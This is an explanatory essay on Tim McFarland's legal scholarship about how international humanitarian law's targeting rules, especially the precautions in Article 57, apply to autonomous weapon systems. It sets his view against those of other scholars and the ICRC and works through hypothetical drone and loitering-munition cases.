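# Tim McFarland on targeting law, precautions in attack and autonomous weapon systems

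## McFarland's work and the targeting rules he applies

Tim McFarland is an Australian legal scholar who studies how international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. McFarland argues that the existing rules already apply to these weapons and that the legal duties remain with people. In his account, using them changes who makes the decisions that the law regulates, when they make them, and what information they base them on.

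McFarland came to law from engineering. The University of Queensland's profile, *Dr Tim McFarland*, lists degrees in engineering and economics, various information technology jobs, and work in the international humanitarian law department of the Australian Red Cross. His earliest publications, two conference papers from 1995, compare methods of controlling a robot arm. He still writes about autonomous weapons as control systems, meaning computers that take in sensor data and send instructions to a gun or a missile. After a law degree, he wrote a doctorate at Melbourne Law School, dated 2017, on the status of autonomous weapon systems under international humanitarian law. He then held research posts, first at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, in an engineering school at the Australian Defence Force Academy, and then at the University of Queensland's law school. The US Air Force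 Office of Scientific Research helped fund his 2020 book, and an Australian defence research centre funded a 2022 article. Both texts carry a notice that the views are his own.

McFarland's main texts are two articles and a book that draws on both. In 2014 he and the international lawyer Tim McCormack published *Mind the Gap*, on whether the developers of an autonomous weapon could be liable for war crimes. In *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*, published in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, McFarland argues that programming a weapon to "make decisions" moves control of those decisions towards the people who develop and deploy it. Citations date this article to 2015 or 2016, because the journal volume is dated 2015 but the article went online in March 2016. The book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020),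 takes much of its chapter on technology from this article and part of its chapter on accountability from *Mind the Gap*.

Two years later, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), McFarland considered how far a person must be able to intervene while a weapon is operating. Three articles followed in 2023. One treats compliance with IHL as a constrained optimisation problem, one concerns trust and control in military AI, and the third, written with Zena Assaad, concerns legal reviews of weapons that continue to learn in the field. As of late 2025, the University of Queensland's list of his works included nothing later. Other lawyers still use the book. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari 2026) cites it among the standard treatments.

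### The scope and verdict of the 2020 book

McFarland examines how current IHL applies to AWS. He leaves out proposals for new law and most discussion of ethics, strategy and arms control. He assesses AWS against Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and contains the main targeting rules. He considers only international armed conflict, meaning war between States, because the law of civil wars differs mainly on points that have little to do with autonomy. He also assumes that the gun or missile itself is lawful, since a chemical shell remains illegal however it is guided.

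In the book, McFarland treats autonomy as an abstract capability that any type of weapon might have, since nobody knows what future systems will look like. He considers only the functions of selecting and engaging targets, so a drone's ability to navigate by itself matters only so far as it helps the drone find and attack something. He deliberately takes no position on whether States should build such weapons.

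McFarland takes his basic definition from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which is also the source of the wording about activation and further intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in promoting IHL, defines the category in much the same way but adds a consequence. In the ICRC's position on autonomous weapon systems (2020), the weapon triggers a strike when sensor data match a generalised "target profile", a stored description of a kind of target. The user therefore does not choose, and may not know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. This matters because several targeting duties depend on what somebody knows.

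Neither definition limits AWS to future weapons. In a post for his publisher, *Is an Autonomous Weapon System Just a Machine?* (2020), McFarland points out that defences which automatically detect and fire on incoming missiles have been in service for decades. Newer systems can be harder to classify. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), Elliot Winter, an international lawyer at Newcastle University, counts the "Bullfrog" as an AWS. The US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog in July 2026. Winter writes that it detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, but his description leaves open whether a person still decides to shoot. If a person does, the Bullfrog does not meet the definition he quotes.

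McFarland takes his rules from Additional Protocol I, which does not bind every State whose weapons he discusses. The treaty had 174 parties when he wrote and 175 by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States signed without ratifying and Israel never signed. Several of his examples are American (Patriot, Phalanx) or Israeli (Harpy, Iron Dome). The Protocol's rules bind those two States only where they restate customary law, the unwritten law formed by what States do in the belief that they are legally obliged to do it. McFarland reports disagreement over whether Article 57, the article on precautions, restates custom. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2000 that it now appears to be custom, and the ICRC agrees, but Christopher Greenwood and others think that parts of it go further than custom does. McFarland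 does not try to settle the matter. He applies the most commonly accepted reading of each rule, which is reasonable in a book about a new technology. Still, the finer wording of Article 57 applies more certainly to Australia, which is a party, than to the United States.

Courtney Westphal, reviewing McFarland's book, quotes as its primary conclusion that IHL presents "no impenetrable barriers" to the continued development and use of AWS. This means that the law does not prohibit AWS as a class, not that any given attack with one would be lawful.

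Winter nevertheless places McFarland among the "more permissive" commentators, partly because of a remark that AWS may greatly reduce the need for direct human intervention. The label is half right. In the matching sentence of his own summary of the 2022 article, McFarland writes of AWS reducing "the need for, or the possibility of," direct intervention, and he raises the point as a complication in working out how much intervention the law demands. A commander who can no longer intervene, rather than one who merely no longer needs to, may be unable to carry out a legal duty, and McFarland's conditions on the use of AWS come from that worry.

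### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction, set out in Article 48 of the Protocol, is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52 protects civilian objects and defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction or capture would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An artillery crew may therefore shell an ammunition depot but not the bakery across the road. The crew also may not fire blindly into the town just because some soldiers are probably there, since Article 51(4) bans attacks not directed at a specific military objective.

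*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes distinction as a rule about what combatants may attack. It calls it a misunderstanding to treat the principle as a test of whether the machine can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, as critics of AWS often do. McFarland similarly argues that if an AWS is a weapon like others, the legal question is whether a State and its forces can meet their obligations while using it. Whether the machine could follow the law as a soldier must is a question that arises only if one regards it as a substitute for the soldier. The weapon's reliability still matters, because Article 51(4)(b) forbids the use of a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective. A recognition system that confuses tractors with tanks often enough would come under that ban.

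Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A lone sniper firing from the roof of a block of flats where sixty people live is a lawful target, but bringing down the building to kill the sniper would almost certainly be excessive. It might not be excessive if the headquarters of an advancing army were in the basement. The rule does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. The words "expected" and "anticipated" refer to what the attacker could foresee beforehand, so a strike that kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen need not have been unlawful. Under Article 57(2)(a)(iii), planners must refrain from deciding to launch an attack that fails this test.

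The rest of Article 57 sets out the other precautions in attack. Queguiner uses it as the primary source for an inventory of the attacker's duties. The article's paragraphs differ in whom they address, which is important for AWS.

| Paragraph | Duty | Whom it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations | Names nobody | A tank commander takes the column around a crowded market |
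| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking it | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | Staff check fresh images of a supposed rocket store |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose means and methods that avoid, or at least minimise, incidental civilian harm | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | They pick a smaller bomb and strike at night, when the street is empty |
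| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from launching an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | They drop the strike because too many families live next door |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves unlawful or the expected harm excessive | Names nobody | A pilot sees a school bus pull up and breaks off |
| 57(2)(c) | Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | Names nobody | The attacker telephones residents before hitting a depot under their flats |
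| 57(3) | Between objectives offering a similar advantage, choose the one expected to endanger civilians least | Names nobody | Engineers cut a railway in open country instead of at the city station |
| 57(4) | Take all reasonable precautions at sea and in the air | Each party to the conflict | A navy checks for ferries before firing on a warship |

Only Article 57(2)(a) specifically addresses planners. The ICRC's casebook accordingly lists verification, choice of means and restraint as obligations of those who plan or decide on an attack, in addition to duties that it states in general terms. The rule on cancelling an attack doesn't specify who must act, so the duty naturally falls on whoever learns of the problem and can stop the attack. In a bombing raid, that may be the pilot. With an AWS, it may be an operator watching a screen, or there may be no such person once the weapon is out of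 contact.

None of these paragraphs prescribes how the attacker must verify or aim. McFarland notes that neither IHL treaties nor customary law mention AWS, so any limit on autonomy must be inferred from the general rules. He explained what this means in practice in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, under the heading *Autonomous control is human control*. Human attackers must do everything feasible to attack only lawful targets, minimize expected civilian harm and call off an attack when circumstances change. They may meet those duties by relying on an AWS in some circumstances, but may need a good deal of direct human involvement in others.

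### Where autonomy falls in the law

Lawyers distinguish weapons law, which governs whether a weapon is lawful in itself, from targeting law, which governs whether a particular use of it is lawful. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, gives the examples of a rifle, a lawful weapon that a soldier can use unlawfully by shooting a civilian, and biological weapons, which are unlawful even against enemy troops. Public debate often confuses the two bodies of law, and Schmitt complains that this confusion had already plagued the argument over armed drones.

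Under the Protocol, weapons law includes the bans on weapons that cause superfluous injury, in Article 35(2), and on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, in Article 51(4)(b) and (c). Article 36 also requires a weapons review, in which a State determines whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few IHL rules that also apply in peacetime.

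"No impenetrable barriers" chiefly answers the first question. It means that autonomy does not by itself put a weapon in the same category as anthrax. The second question must still be answered for every attack. AWS make the two questions harder to separate, because the weapon does part of the work of choosing a target. Reviewers of an AWS therefore have to examine its targeting software, whereas they can review a rifle without asking how soldiers pick their targets. McFarland accordingly discusses the review of targeting software in the same few pages of the book in which he separates weapons law from targeting law.

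McFarland further divides targeting law into substantive and procedural rules. Substantive rules determine what an attacker may hit and how much incidental harm is too much. Procedural rules, according to the summary of the book's chapter *Targeting Law* (2020), concern how to assess the legal status of a potential target, what precautions to take in planning and conducting an attack, and who is responsible for those tasks. McFarland treats autonomy as a procedural matter. A truck full of shells is a military objective whether a gunner recognises it through binoculars or a program matches it to a target profile, and the family in the car behind are civilians either way. Installing software in a weapon doesn't change those classifications, but it does change the procedure for operating the weapon, including who checks the truck, how long before the shot they check it, and whether anyone can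 still call off the shot. The chapter also rejects the idea that people could be wholly absent from an operation using such a weapon, then traces human and machine contributions through a six-step targeting process.

The division works well for distinction but less well for proportionality, where the substantive test itself refers to what someone expects and anticipates. If a planner forms that expectation hours before the weapon finds its target, a change in procedure has altered the facts to which the substantive rule applies, even though its wording has not changed. Most scholars, McFarland included, ask how the law applies to the technology. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy chapter from December 2025, instead examines how the use of AI in targeting influences the law. If armed forces come to treat a software estimate as the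 proper way to form an expectation of civilian harm, their procedure could in time change what "excessive" means in practice, and autonomy would no longer be a purely procedural matter.

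## What changes when software makes the targeting choice

McFarland treats autonomy as a matter of procedure because of his view of what a computer does. He set out that view in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*, where he argues from the meaning of "autonomous" to a claim about who decides on an attack.

McFarland treats autonomy as the degree to which an operator leaves a function to a machine, rather than as a fixed property of the machine. It can differ from one function to another and from one day to the next. An unmanned cargo helicopter may find its own way over a mountain range but have no means of attacking anything. A warship's crew may let a Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, fire without approval on the open sea but insist on approving every shot near a busy harbour. The gun and its software are the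 same in both places, but near the harbour the crew takes back a choice it had left to the machine. Ordinary remotely piloted drones fall outside the argument because a pilot still aims and fires, even though nobody is on board.

In McFarland's view, software that takes over a targeting choice does not make a decision in the legal sense. A computer carries out instructions that people stored in it beforehand. When engineers say that a weapon "decides" to fire, he takes them to mean only that the computer starts the action as programmed, without a command from the operator at that moment. He treats other human-sounding words the same way. A later definition of his, which Jensen (2020) borrows in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, attributes "intent" to an autonomous system but explains it as an encoded representation of a goal. McFarland adds that machines are not subjects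 of IHL, so the law places no duties on them, and he considers it a remote possibility that they ever will be.

Somebody must still make the choices that the law regulates, such as what to attack. McFarland concludes that if the operator no longer makes them and the computer cannot, they have passed to the people who define the system's behaviour and the people who send it into action. Similarly, a council that sets a speed camera to trigger at 60 kilometres an hour has made the traffic policy, even though it doesn't know which drivers will be fined.

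The council decided on a rule, but it is less obvious that it decided to fine that driver. McFarland acknowledges in a footnote that his argument raises further questions about what counts as a "decision" for legal purposes. Sari, an international lawyer at Exeter, notes that target selection in NATO doctrine is a long process. It narrows a pool of candidates through political, operational and legal filters, and ends with a check that the object in the sights is the one on the list. An AWS takes over only the later steps, such as finding vehicles that match the operator's target profile, so Sari concludes that even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not automate all of target selection. This supports McFarland's claim that people are still choosing, although no person now picks out the individual vehicle that is attacked.

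### The drone and the 95% match

McFarland gives the example of a drone instructed to fire if its software matches a face to a wanted person's with more than 95% confidence. If the wanted person is a militia commander and the drone fires at a man stepping out of a barber's shop, who chose that man as the target?

Several people contributed to the drone's selection of the man outside the barber's shop. An intelligence officer put the militia commander's photograph on file in March. Developers had already built the recognition software and measured its error rate, and somebody had set the threshold at 95%. An officer launched the drone over the town on Thursday morning. None of them chose the man, unless choosing a description amounts to choosing whoever fits it. A sniper on the roof opposite would have chosen that particular man at ten past four, after seeing that he was carrying a toddler.

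So the human decision has become more general, because it covers anyone who matches. It also comes earlier, by hours in the officer's case and by months or years in the developers'. And it rests on different information, which is not always worse. The developers may know their software's error rate from 100,000 trial faces, while no sniper knows how often he misidentifies a face, but the developers cannot know about anything that changed on Thursday afternoon.

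An example shows what a general rule can do, using invented numbers rather than figures from McFarland or any real weapon. Taken at face value, a "95%" threshold means that a match at the threshold is right 95 times in 100. A force that fires on 100 such matches should expect to hit five people who merely resemble its intended targets. Whoever set the threshold accepted that error rate, perhaps after careful thought, but did not choose any of the five people.

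However, a confidence score often means something weaker than that. It may measure only how alike two images are, without accounting for how many strangers pass the camera. Suppose that at this setting the software recognises the wanted man nine times out of ten, and mistakes a stranger for him once in 1,000. If he lives in a remote compound with 20 other people, scanning everyone there once should produce an average of 0.9 correct matches and 0.02 false ones, so about 98% of matches would be right. If the drone instead scans him and 10,000 strangers in a market town, it should average 0.9 correct matches and ten false ones, so about 92% of matches would be wrong. If the drone carries a single missile and fires at the first match in the town, it has roughly a 9% chance of hitting the right man, assuming he is equally likely to appear at any point in the day.

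The rule was the same at the compound and in the town. The developers knew the one-in-1,000 error rate but not where the drone would fly. The officer knew the town but may have thought "95%" meant that anyone the drone fired at was 95% likely to be a lawful target. The decisions the operator used to make are now split between them, and unless someone considers the error rate together with the size of the crowd, nobody has judged the risk.

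Armed forces have always used weapons with known error rates, such as artillery shells, which scatter. But a stray shell lands near a target that a person chose. With the drone over the market town, the software chooses the wrong man and the drone aims at him accurately.

### Software that learns

The claim that a computer only executes its program is harder to accept when nobody wrote the program line by line, as with software that recognises faces. Developers train such software instead, which McFarland describes as showing it example data along with the correct responses to induce the behaviour they want. He calls the process inductive and therefore error-prone, because the situations in which the system is later used will always differ somewhat from the examples. Even so, he holds that training only adds a layer of abstraction between the developer and the behaviour, and doesn't create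 a new decision-maker. The computer runs a trained model as it runs any other program, and people still chose the examples, the goal and the tests.

This account seems right about the machine but less convincing about the developer. A developer might train software to find rocket launchers using photographs in which most of the launchers happen to sit under camouflage netting. The software could learn to react to the netting, and months later the weapon could fire on a farmer's greenhouse with shade cloth over the roof. It is hard to say that the developer decided to attack greenhouses, because nobody had them in mind and the program contains no reference to them.

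The developer did decide to release software whose mistakes nobody had fully explored, and that may be a serious fault. A shipping company that sends out a ferry without inspecting the hull has decided to run a risk, and must answer for it, but it has not decided to sink the ferry. A developer can therefore be responsible for an outcome that nobody decided on (whether that extends to criminal liability is a separate matter). McFarland's thesis links responsibility to control, since he writes that responsibility for the regulated decisions passes along with control of them. In the greenhouse case, responsibility may well have passed, but it is hard to find anyone who had control.

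McFarland concedes that the causal link between a human decision and an eventual outcome may weaken as systems become more autonomous, and he cites two engineers, Anthony Finn and Steve Scheding, who wrote that the state of such a system becomes harder to predict. He also suggests there may be limits to how well IHL can regulate the changed relationship between soldiers and their weapons. The causal link is weaker still for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because its software may have changed since it was tested.

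The concession creates a problem for McFarland. His account of the computer establishes that the machine didn't decide to hit the greenhouse, but not that somebody else did. Perhaps nobody decided, in which case the legal question is whether the law required somebody to.

### If the machine performed as well as a soldier

McFarland sorts objections of this kind by asking whether any legal objection would remain if the system performed as well as a human. The complaint that the drone confuses strangers with militia commanders is about performance, and better software would resolve it. An objection that would still remain must be about the absence of a person.

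Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, reads Article 57 as prescribing an analysis without saying that a human must carry it out. He thinks the legal standard should be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible". In a companion article, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), he supports this reading by pointing to disagreement among States. At UN talks in 2019, Greece and Germany held that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, while the United Kingdom said that many safeguards over a weapon's whole life together establish control. In the same year, the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Jensen concludes that the law does not currently require a human decision, because States have reached no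 consensus.

That inference is too quick. The disagreement shows that States have not agreed on a *new* rule about human control, but it doesn't settle the meaning of rules that most of them accepted decades ago. Article 57(2)(a) places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which would be an odd way to refer to software. At one point, Jensen counts an autonomous weapon among those who execute attacks and bear responsibility. McFarland could not accept this, because he holds that the law places no duties on machines. Both would allow States to use AWS, but for different reasons: Jensen would let the machine apply the law, while McFarland insists that it only carries out people's instructions.

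Jensen has better evidence in a scenario from the targeting scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot bombs an enemy position in bad weather without seeing it. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance, and gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis. If the law permits that raid, it can't require the person who releases the weapon to judge the target afresh. But a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already examined the position, whereas nobody had examined the man outside the barber's shop. The scenario therefore shows that people may divide the judgement among themselves, but not that they may skip it.

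Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, take the opposite view, that the objection remains however well the machine performs. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, put their case to a UN experts' meeting in Geneva. Lieblich argued that most modern wars pit a powerful State against armed groups in places where no other authority can protect civilians. Such a State wields power over individuals much as a government does, so the principles of administrative law should bind it. One of those principles forbids officials to give up their discretion in advance. They must consider each case, both out of respect for the person affected and because nobody can foresee enough to write good rules for everything. Lieblich therefore reads the duty of "constant care" in Article 57(1) as a duty to exercise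 discretion until the last moment before firing. He also notes that European data protection law gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions by computer alone, and doubts that States may impose on foreigners what they would not accept for their own citizens.

Lieblich and McFarland both say that the software merely follows its program. McFarland infers that people exercised their judgement earlier. Lieblich objects that the duty is to exercise judgement at the time of the attack. He also thinks that the commander who launches the weapon cannot supply this judgement. He argues that a commander who cannot predict what the weapon will do has not really exercised discretion over it, and that a weapon simple enough to predict would be too crude to satisfy IHL.

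This dilemma holds over a market town but not everywhere. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) records that armed forces already use AWS against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. A fairly crude and predictable weapon can be good enough there. (The same paper warns that armed forces are loosening those constraints, so Lieblich's dilemma may come to apply more often.)

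Lieblich's handling of older weapons also weakens the conclusion that software may never make the final targeting decision. A bullet can't be recalled after it is fired either. Lieblich answers that the gap between the human choice and the impact is too short for circumstances to change. If so, the objection to software depends on how long the gap lasts and how much can happen in it, which is a question of degree. The Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar, can stay up for nine hours. Whether that is too long depends on whether it is circling over an empty sea or a city. Even administrative law is less strict than the argument needs. In *British Oxygen*, which Lieblich cites against binding one's discretion in advance, the House of Lords let a ministry apply a general rule to grant applications as long as it would still listen to anyone with something new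 to say.

The two sides also have different wars in mind. McFarland confines his book to wars between States, where the comparison with government is least convincing. Lieblich does try to extend the duty to enemy soldiers, arguing that the moral case for killing them depends on the threat they pose, but he accepts that the law may not yet require this.

The words "constant care" give Lieblich firmer support than administrative law does, and some of that support comes from Jensen's own article. Jensen quotes the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations by a group of experts that included him. The experts held that constant care requires situational awareness at all times, not only during preparation, and they placed the duty on "individuals". Jensen instead requires that the *system* be able to exercise constant care. If machines have no legal duties, as McFarland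 says, a person has to remain aware on the system's behalf. This is less than Lieblich and Benvenisti want, because a crew can monitor the radar carefully without approving each shot, but more than McFarland's transfer of decisions provides by itself, because a developer whose work ended long before the attack isn't monitoring it. Whether the planner must also verify each target after launch depends on the narrower wording of Article 57(2).

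Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) raise a different kind of objection in *Programmed to Obey*. They grant for the sake of argument that AWS may follow the law better than soldiers do, but object that IHL permits the killing of enemy soldiers without ever requiring it, so a human can always decline. They cite an example from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, in which George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, had a half-dressed enemy in view and did not shoot, partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that the difference between a soldier's decision and a programmer's isn't obvious. They argue that the soldier can still change course at the last moment, for reasons nobody foresaw, whereas an AWS uses force wherever the law allows it.

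This is a weak reading of current IHL. Shooting the man would have been lawful, and Shany and Shereshevsky themselves find more support for a requirement of human control in human rights law than in IHL. States can also build in restraint by giving a weapon narrower instructions than the law would allow, but this spares only the people they think of in advance. A developer who hadn't read Orwell probably wouldn't think to write an exception for men holding up their trousers.

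## Distinction, proportionality and precautions through the steps of an attack

In *Targeting Law*, McFarland rejects the idea of an attack without people. The chapter's six-step process offers a way to work out how much human judgement an attack needs, and when, for one weapon on one mission, which is easier than working it out for AWS in general.

One of McFarland's examples is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars. Sari describes how it works, based on the manufacturer's account. Before launch, the crew programs it to fly to a set area and circle there, searching for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives at a source that matches. If the radar goes silent before impact, the munition aborts the attack. The crew doesn't need to know where any radar is. People choose the area, the contents of the library and how close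 a match must be, but not the individual radar.

The ICRC wants new treaty limits on AWS, but it agrees with McFarland up to this point, because it holds that a human always decides to launch. But people can be involved in an attack without doing what the law requires of them. For example, a sergeant who launches a Harpy on a lieutenant's order is certainly involved, even without knowing what is in its library or in the search area. McFarland is permissive about what people must do. In a passage that Sari quotes, he finds no explicit requirement for targeting steps "to be completed directly by a human rather than via software".

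### The six steps

McFarland takes the steps from Ian Henderson, an Australian military lawyer who set out the rules on attacks as a sequence in *The Contemporary Law of Targeting* (2009). The index of McFarland's book links his discussion of the process to the paragraphs of Additional Protocol I listed in the second column below. The last two columns apply the steps to a munition like the Harpy. These columns and the two missions that follow are illustrations, not summaries of McFarland's text.

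| Step | Rule | What the software can do | What people must settle before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Locate and observe the target and its surroundings | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Detect a radar signal and home in on its source | Which area to search, for how long, and what else is there |
| 2. Assess whether the target is lawful | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Compare the signal with the library | Whether every radar type in the library is a military objective, and how close a match must be |
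| 3. Take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Stay inside a boundary | Where the boundary runs, and whether another weapon or another hour would endanger fewer civilians |
| 4. Assess proportionality | Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | Obey a no-strike zone, but not weigh harm against advantage | Whether any strike that could happen in the area and period would be excessive |
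| 5. Fire | Articles 51(4) and 57(1) | Choose a matching radar and dive | Whether the information behind the earlier steps is still current |
| 6. Monitor, and cancel or suspend if necessary | Article 57(2)(b) | Abort if the signal stops | Who watches, what they can see, and how they can call off the attack |

In Henderson's order, the attacker finds the target before firing. With a Harpy, the crew launches first and the munition finds a radar later, perhaps after an hour. Before launch, people can therefore carry out the first four steps only for a kind of target in a given area and period. Whether that is good enough depends largely on how similar the possible strikes are.

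### Over the open sea

Suppose a navy sends the munition over open sea where enemy warships operate. The munition's library lists only the radars those ships use to aim their air-defence missiles.

Distinction is easy here. The ICRC counts military radars and warships as military objectives "by nature", which means that their military character doesn't depend on how they are being used at the time. A missile-guidance radar on an enemy warship is therefore much less likely to change status while the munition is in the air than a hotel housing troops, which is a lawful target only because of that use and may stop being one when they leave.

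Sari points out that the Harpy also recognises its target by the hostile signal that defines the category. He contrasts it with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns what a type of target looks like and then searches for it with a camera. If a force let such a bomb choose among several objects, its appearance-based match would only be a stand-in for the facts that make something a lawful target, and the verification would be only as good as that stand-in. Sari adds that if the bomb could adjust its own target profiles, it would be hard to tell whether it was applying a legal classification that people had made or making a new one.

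A signal identifies a model of radar but not its owner, and a neutral navy may have bought the same model. If a neutral frigate is due to pass through the search area, the attacking navy's planners must wait, move the area or take that radar out of the library. They must also check for ferries and fishing boats. Once they have done so, the possible strikes are much alike, because each would hit an enemy warship with few or no civilians near enough to be hurt. One judgement before launch can cover them all, and it may still hold hours later.

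### Beside the hospital

Suppose an army sends the same munition over a town to disable an air-defence radar before its own aircraft fly past. The radar is on a truck parked beside the hospital.

Distinction is no harder than it was at sea. The radar is still a military objective, its signal still matches the library, and the munition would hit what it aimed at. But it senses only radar signals, so it can't detect the hospital, and it would dive just as it would over the sea. (The enemy may have broken the law by parking there. Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, that doesn't release the attacker from its duties towards civilians.)

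Somebody therefore has to make the proportionality judgement before launch. Sari, citing McFarland, says there is near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI can't make the judgements it requires. If the planners know where the radar is, they can weigh the likely deaths in the hospital against the value of destroying the radar, but often they will know only that it is somewhere in the town.

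Suppose the truck could be in any of 40 places, all equally likely, and a strike would kill 30 patients at the one beside the hospital and no civilians at the other 39. The average is 0.75 deaths per strike, which a planner might well accept in return for getting the aircraft through. A statistician could read the harm that "may be expected" in Article 51(5)(b) as that average, but the strike beside the hospital might still be plainly excessive.

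The ICRC's test rules out this averaging, since it requires users to ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the search area and at any time while the weapon is active. Sari's position does too, because he holds that nobody can assess the harm or the advantage without knowing the actual target and its immediate surroundings. So if the hospital strike would be excessive, the planners must keep the search area well away from the hospital, find the radar first, or use another weapon.

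### When the judgement expires

A sound judgement holds only while the facts behind it remain true. Suppose a surveillance drone films the radar in an empty quarry outside the town at 2.00 a.m. and then flies home. The planners conclude that a strike there would harm no civilians, and the crew launches the munition at 2.05. The radar's crew needs 15 minutes to pack up, ten to drive to the hospital and five to start transmitting again, so the radar could be operating beside the hospital from 2.30. Sari cites a search time of two and a half hours for the Harpy, which means the munition could still be circling two hours later.

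The military advantage can also shrink. If the army's aircraft pass the town at 2.20 and are home by 3.00, destroying the radar at 4.00 no longer protects that raid. The ICRC accepts that a force sending loitering munitions against radars, as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, may weigh each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack, but the whole attack must be a finite event with defined limits. A munition still searching for a radar an hour after the aircraft have landed is probably outside those limits.

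The judgement therefore expires at 2.30, when a fact it depends on could first have changed enough to matter. The planners could set the munition to destroy itself by then, or draw its search area tightly around the quarry so that it ignores the radar anywhere else. They could also keep the drone over the quarry and renew the judgement minute by minute, if somebody could still call off the munition. The ICRC wants new rules to limit the duration and area of AWS attacks for much the same reason. A larger area or a longer mission makes it more likely that a change will invalidate what people decided at the start.

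### Whether verification can be complete at launch

When a crew launches a Harpy without knowing where any radar is, has anybody verified the target?

The ICRC reasons from the premise that humans must make the legal assessments. With an AWS, they can make them only before activation, so the ICRC treats the attack as beginning at activation. At that point, the user must ensure that whatever later triggers a strike will be a military objective when the weapon hits it.

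Sari reads this as requiring operators to complete target verification before activation. That is a fair reading of the ICRC's passage on when an attack begins, but it makes the ICRC's position sound more rigid than it is. The ICRC holds that people must judge all the possible strikes in advance, and it also wants attackers to keep gathering information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It considers advance instructions insufficient on their own, and it wants users to be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it.

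Sari divides verification into four elements. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the target is lawful, and confirms that the target about to be hit is the one the attacker checked. He calls the last element "individuation". With the Harpy, people complete the legal element before launch, when they decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. The software does at least part of the other three by picking up signals, testing how well they match and singling out one source.

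Sari argues that nobody can finish this verification at launch, because there is not yet a particular object to verify. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object on the road is a launcher or a lorry. He relies on case law and on the wording of Article 57(2)(a)(i), which concerns "the objectives to be attacked" rather than types of objective. In *Strugar*, a case about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the Yugoslavia tribunal did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence about the specific targets and found none.

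This argument is convincing for verification but weaker when Sari extends it to proportionality, which he says applies only once the AWS has chosen its actual target. The planners' duty under Article 57(2)(a)(iii) concerns *deciding to launch* an attack. If the duty arose only after launch, when nobody could reach the munition, no one could fulfil it.

Sari sees the danger and insists that planners remain bound. He says they can send the weapon's sensor data to a person who can make the judgement, build a system that can make it, or program the weapon to break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk. He describes the Harpy as needing no human confirmation and sensing only radar signals. Over the town, it could break off the attack only if people had already marked the hospital on its map. So in practice the planners must make the proportionality judgement before launch, as the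 ICRC says.

### Whether a machine may make a legal assessment

The dispute over timing stems from a broader one over delegation. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, trace this broader dispute to two views of IHL. On one view, the law regulates only effects, so armed forces may combine people and machines however they like if the results are lawful. On the other, the law also requires humans to make certain judgements.

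The ICRC takes the second view. It accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that determining whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Its main reason is that legal status often depends on context that a target profile can't capture. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to fire it.

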